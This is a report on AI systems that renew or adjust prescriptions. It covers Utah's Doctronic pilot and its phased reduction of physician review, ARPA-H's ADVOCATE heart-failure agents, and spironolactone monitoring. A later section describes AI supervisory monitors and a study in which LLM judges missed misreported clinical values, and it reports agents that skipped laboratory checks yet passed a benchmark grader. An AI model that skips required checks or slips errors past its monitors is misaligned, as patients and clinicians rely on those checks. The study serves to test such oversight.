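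The listed changes do not include replacing the language model. A new model could record the same sentence differently even if the dosing rules stay the same. A clinic can check for this by keeping a set of test recordings with known answers, including quiet voices, strong accents and low readings, and rerunning them after each update.

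## Utah renewals and heart-failure agents: less physician review

In Utah, an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic decides whether patients can renew existing prescriptions. In August 2026, physicians were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, but the state plans to reduce those checks in stages. Unlike UpDoc's software, which changes insulin doses under a clinician-approved protocol, Doctronic's is not allowed to change doses. A renewal is still a dosing decision, because the patient keeps taking the same amount for up to 90 days. In the earlier warfarin example, the clinic twice left the dose unchanged, and one of those times the patient needed a new test within a week.

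According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, so it is still unsettled whether the system meets the federal definition of a device.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the pilot. Despite its title, it is a contract that the parties signed in October 2025. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The contract lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

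Patients prove their identity online and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then compares them with dispensing records in the Surescripts network. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and ask a Doctronic physician to review it.

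The contract reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe these phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so physicians could have to check 2,250 prescriptions under that rule. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The contract is the better source, although the state can amend the protocol in writing.

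The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before phase two but doesn't define that with a number either.

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, about seven months after the announcement. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) was also reporting on Utah pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's contract runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

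### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians found no errors at all in the first 250 patients. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that would still be reasonably compatible with this result:

3 / 250 = 1.2%

If the true error rate were 1.2%, or about one renewal in 83, a run of 250 patients without an error would still happen about 5% of the time. Such a run therefore doesn't rule out an error rate that high. For 1,250 patients without an error, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.24%, or about one in 417.

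These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare, dangerous ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of affecting none of the first 250. Those patients are also spread over 192 drugs, an average of between one and two per drug. Good results with allergy tablets are little evidence of safety with spironolactone, a heart-failure drug on the list that can raise potassium to a dangerous level.

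The sampling in phase three would rarely catch an individual mistake. If two of a month's renewals are dangerous and physicians review a random 5%, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 19%. The patient may already have the tablets by the time a physician reviews the renewal. Sampling is more useful for noticing that the system as a whole has got worse, for example after an update.

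### The five-month results

In May 2026, Utah released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures from the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

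Some press accounts also give an agreement rate of 97%, which includes a second review. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case and usually found the renewal appropriate. The 97% is therefore the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians supported. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
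|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| Refer | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure better shows what physician review adds, because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician who had also seen the 655 approved renewals might have questioned some of them. Without review, 65 of the 1,000 requests would have ended in a renewal that the first physician wanted to look into further.

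Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a drug, the physician could make the same mistake as the AI. They also worked for Doctronic, and they reviewed renewals the AI had already recommended, which can lead to automation bias. The state has since started an independent review.

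Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests it was too cautious about. That would save physicians' time, but a looser system might also approve some of the 193 cases it was right to refer. The company could check this by rerunning those cases before the change. The state's AI office welcomes the caution for now and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

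The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Reviewers rated the risk from disagreements between physicians and the AI as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse, but the state considers harm to typical users unlikely.

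### Does anyone check the laboratory results?

The AI asks patients whether they have had the blood tests their treatment requires, but the contract does not require it to see the results, and Surescripts does not reliably contain them. A patient may truthfully report having had a test without knowing that the result was abnormal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) states that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list in the contract, which includes two drugs that clinicians routinely monitor with blood tests, spironolactone and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memo itself describes creatinine as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list.

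The office considered requiring access to a patient's health record for renewal, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or book a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they declined. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring access could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. But people without a regular doctor are also less likely to have recent test results, which makes renewing their prescriptions riskier.

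For some drugs, the memo proposes stricter conditions.

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before each renewal, a physician visit at about day 90 and then twice a year, and current laboratory values on file before release |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A test of blood salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90 |
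| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | A physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeats | Removal from the list |

The memo does not propose a blocking flag that would require current laboratory values before release for spironolactone, although its reason for checking blood salts with chlorthalidone applies at least as strongly to spironolactone.

### The case for the pilot and against it

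Utah's main argument for AI renewals is that they improve access to medicines. The memo cites estimates that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

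The state also argues that human prescribers often renew drugs with little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on their own records. This is a fair criticism of ordinary practice, but the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that recent test results matter most in long-term disease, which the pilot treats.

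The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of phase one but not of the later phases, in which the prescription goes out before a physician reviews it. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

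In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a more sympathetic criticism by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy. She thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than dismissal, but in March she found little evidence of how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has partly addressed these concerns by publishing results and starting its own review. State slides list Mello as a member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group.

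Mello's concern about liability is harder to settle. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memo proposes removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The contract itself leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy.

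Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. An expiry date therefore works as a crude blocking flag, which can interrupt treatment when nothing is wrong but also gives someone a reason to order an overdue test. Utah keeps part of this safeguard by limiting how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician.

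### ADVOCATE: agents that change heart-failure drugs

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding AI agents with wider powers through a programme called ADVOCATE. The programme focuses on heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. In its original call for proposals, ARPA-H asked for an agent that writes and modifies prescriptions and recommends when a clinician should step in. The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first.

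ARPA-H has chosen these teams:

| Task | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for patients | Atman Health | A voice assistant built on a clinical decision engine |
| Agent for patients | Tempus AI | An extension of its health app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring |
| Agent for patients | UpDoc | A conversational agent whose proposed actions must pass rules written by clinicians |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | Software that watches the patient-facing agents for unsafe advice |
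| Use in health systems | Duke University | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Use in health systems | Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Kaiser Permanente plans to start in shadow mode, in which nobody acts on the agent's recommendations, and to run randomised trials. Shadow mode lets clinicians compare the agent's doses with their own at no risk to patients. Like the sepsis records, it cannot show how patients would have responded to the agent's doses, so the trials are essential.

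The developers of the patient-facing agents must submit an application to FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, which leaves little time for a long trial. If a team spends a year building its agent and six months following patients, it has six months left to recruit them and analyse the results.

### Adjusting spironolactone

Spironolactone is a good test for such an agent. The drug blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. It helps many people with heart failure live longer, but it raises blood potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart with little warning. The risk increases as kidney function declines.

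The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 guidance calls for potassium and kidney function tests 1 and 4 weeks after a patient starts the drug or increases the dose, then at 8 and 12 weeks, at 6, 9 and 12 months, and every four months after that. Estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) measures how well the kidneys filter blood.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, or eGFR below 30 | Halve the dose and monitor closely |
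| Potassium above 6.0 mmol/L, or eGFR below 20 | Stop the drug and get specialist advice |

The 2022 American guideline advises stopping the drug if potassium cannot be kept below 5.5. A developer therefore has to choose which guidance to follow and keep the limits up to date.

An invented patient shows how the European limits would work.

| Week | Potassium | eGFR | Daily dose | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
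| 0 | 4.4 mmol/L | 52 | Start 25 mg | Week 1 |
| 1 | 4.7 mmol/L | 50 | Stay at 25 mg | Week 4 |
| 4 | 4.8 mmol/L | 49 | Increase to 50 mg | Week 5 |
| 5 | 5.7 mmol/L | 42 | Reduce to 25 mg | Within days |

Now suppose the patient misses the test in week 5. The latest potassium on record, 4.8, comes from before the increase, so it doesn't reflect the higher dose. It is below every limit, so an agent that used it without checking the date would continue with 50 mg. The agent therefore has to compare the date of each result with the date of the last dose change.

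A missing test should always block an increase. Whether to continue the current dose depends on the patient. Someone who has been stable for a year could reasonably take the same dose for a few more days while the clinic arranges a test. A patient whose dose was recently increased would be safer returning to the previous dose until the result arrives. A patient who is vomiting or has started trimethoprim, an antibiotic that also raises potassium, should pause the drug and have a test that day. These rules are judgements, and a heart-failure specialist should approve them before an agent uses them.

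Briefly pausing spironolactone is usually much safer than pausing insulin in someone with type 1 diabetes, but during a long pause the patient loses spironolactone's protection. When a required test is missing, the agent should therefore alert a named person who has to follow it up, rather than just refuse to recommend a dose.

A 90-day renewal issued just after a dose increase would last beyond the tests due at weeks 1, 4, 8 and 12. Even if Doctronic's AI correctly renewed the dose on the label, the patient could collect three months of tablets without having any of those tests.

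### Can one AI supervise another?

Stanford's supervisory system will check the patient-facing agents in three stages, using more computing power at each one. It will filter for outliers, apply fixed rules, and then have an auditing agent research the case and give a reason for each finding. This order saves money but could let some errors through. For example, a dose of 50 mg after a missed potassium test is not an outlier, because 50 mg is a common dose. If the filter passed on only unusual cases, the rules would never be applied to this one. Applying simple rules to every dose change would be safer and would cost almost nothing.

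*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well language models supervise other agents. The study used a simulated health record in which agents look up results and order drugs or tests. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one deliberate error, such as a skipped laboratory check or a dose ten times too high. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

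The study's main measure is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Judges shown only the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges also shown the agent's actions, the data from the record and the agent's reasoning scored 0.75. The data improved the score greatly, but the reasoning did not, and it made misreported values harder for judges to notice.

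A program with fixed rules caught different errors from the language models.

| Error | Caught by the rules | Caught by the average AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 70% | 49% |

MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. A review covered 40 cases that judges had wrongly passed as safe. In nine explanations, the judges noted that a reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to raise a flag.

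A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding the rules raised this to 97%. That supports Stanford's plan to combine the two methods. Adding more judges helped much less, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. The six together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. Similarly, the San Francisco overdose passed several human checks because those checks were not independent.

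The 97% figure leaves out false alarms from the rules, because Ghafouri included a correct run only if it had already passed them. In a real clinic, the rules would sometimes flag a sound decision, for example when a patient had the blood test at another hospital. The tasks were also short, each faulty run had only one error, and most of the correct medication orders came from scripts rather than agents.

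Judges also raise false alarms. If 1% of an agent's actions were faulty, three out of four warnings from the best judge would be false. Clinicians may then begin to dismiss the warnings, as happens with hospital prescribing alerts.

The study also found that agents sometimes skipped checks on their own. The benchmark's original grader accepted 587 unaltered runs. In nine of them, the agent correctly decided not to order a drug but never looked up the result that would justify the decision. The same grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deliberately removed a laboratory check. An agent can therefore score well while skipping checks, as long as the patients in the benchmark do not need a different dose.

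Doctronic's safety plan includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation. If a patient wrongly says that a potassium test was normal, the model may have no laboratory record to check the claim against. In Ghafouri's study, access to the record raised the judges' score on misreported values by 0.64. Giving the model laboratory results would therefore probably help more than adding a second reviewer.

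### Orders that stand unless someone vetoes them

Hospitals can also reduce review by letting an AI system's order stand unless a clinician vetoes it. One such system, daGOAT, forecasts severe graft-versus-host disease, in which a stem-cell donor's immune cells attack the transplant patient's body, and orders a preventive drug.

Suppose such a system issues 1,000 orders, 50 of them wrong. Clinicians review 90% of the orders and stop every wrong one they see.

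| Result | Clinician must approve | Clinician may veto |
|---|---|---|
| Correct orders that go ahead | 855 | 950 |
| Correct orders that nobody answers, so treatment does not start | 95 | 0 |
| Wrong orders that go ahead | 0 | 5 |

With the veto, 95 more patients get a treatment they need, but five receive a drug they should not have. This trade-off is good if the disease is dangerous, the drug is fairly safe and treatment cannot wait, but it would be poor for a drug that can kill after a single wrong dose. Real clinicians would also miss some of the wrong orders they reviewed, making both designs less safe.

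A low veto rate is hard to interpret because a clinician may have agreed with an order or never opened it. A trial of a system like this should therefore record how many orders clinicians opened in time to stop them.

In Utah's phase two, physicians review a renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, so they have less control than a veto would give them. If they disagree, they may have to reach a patient who has already started the tablets. A short delay before release would give them a chance to stop the prescription, and most patients who renew before they run out could wait a day.

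The right default can also differ between dose changes for the same drug. An increase in spironolactone can wait for a clinician's approval, but if potassium rises to 5.7, a reduction could take effect unless the clinician vetoes it, because waiting is more dangerous than a few days on a lower dose.
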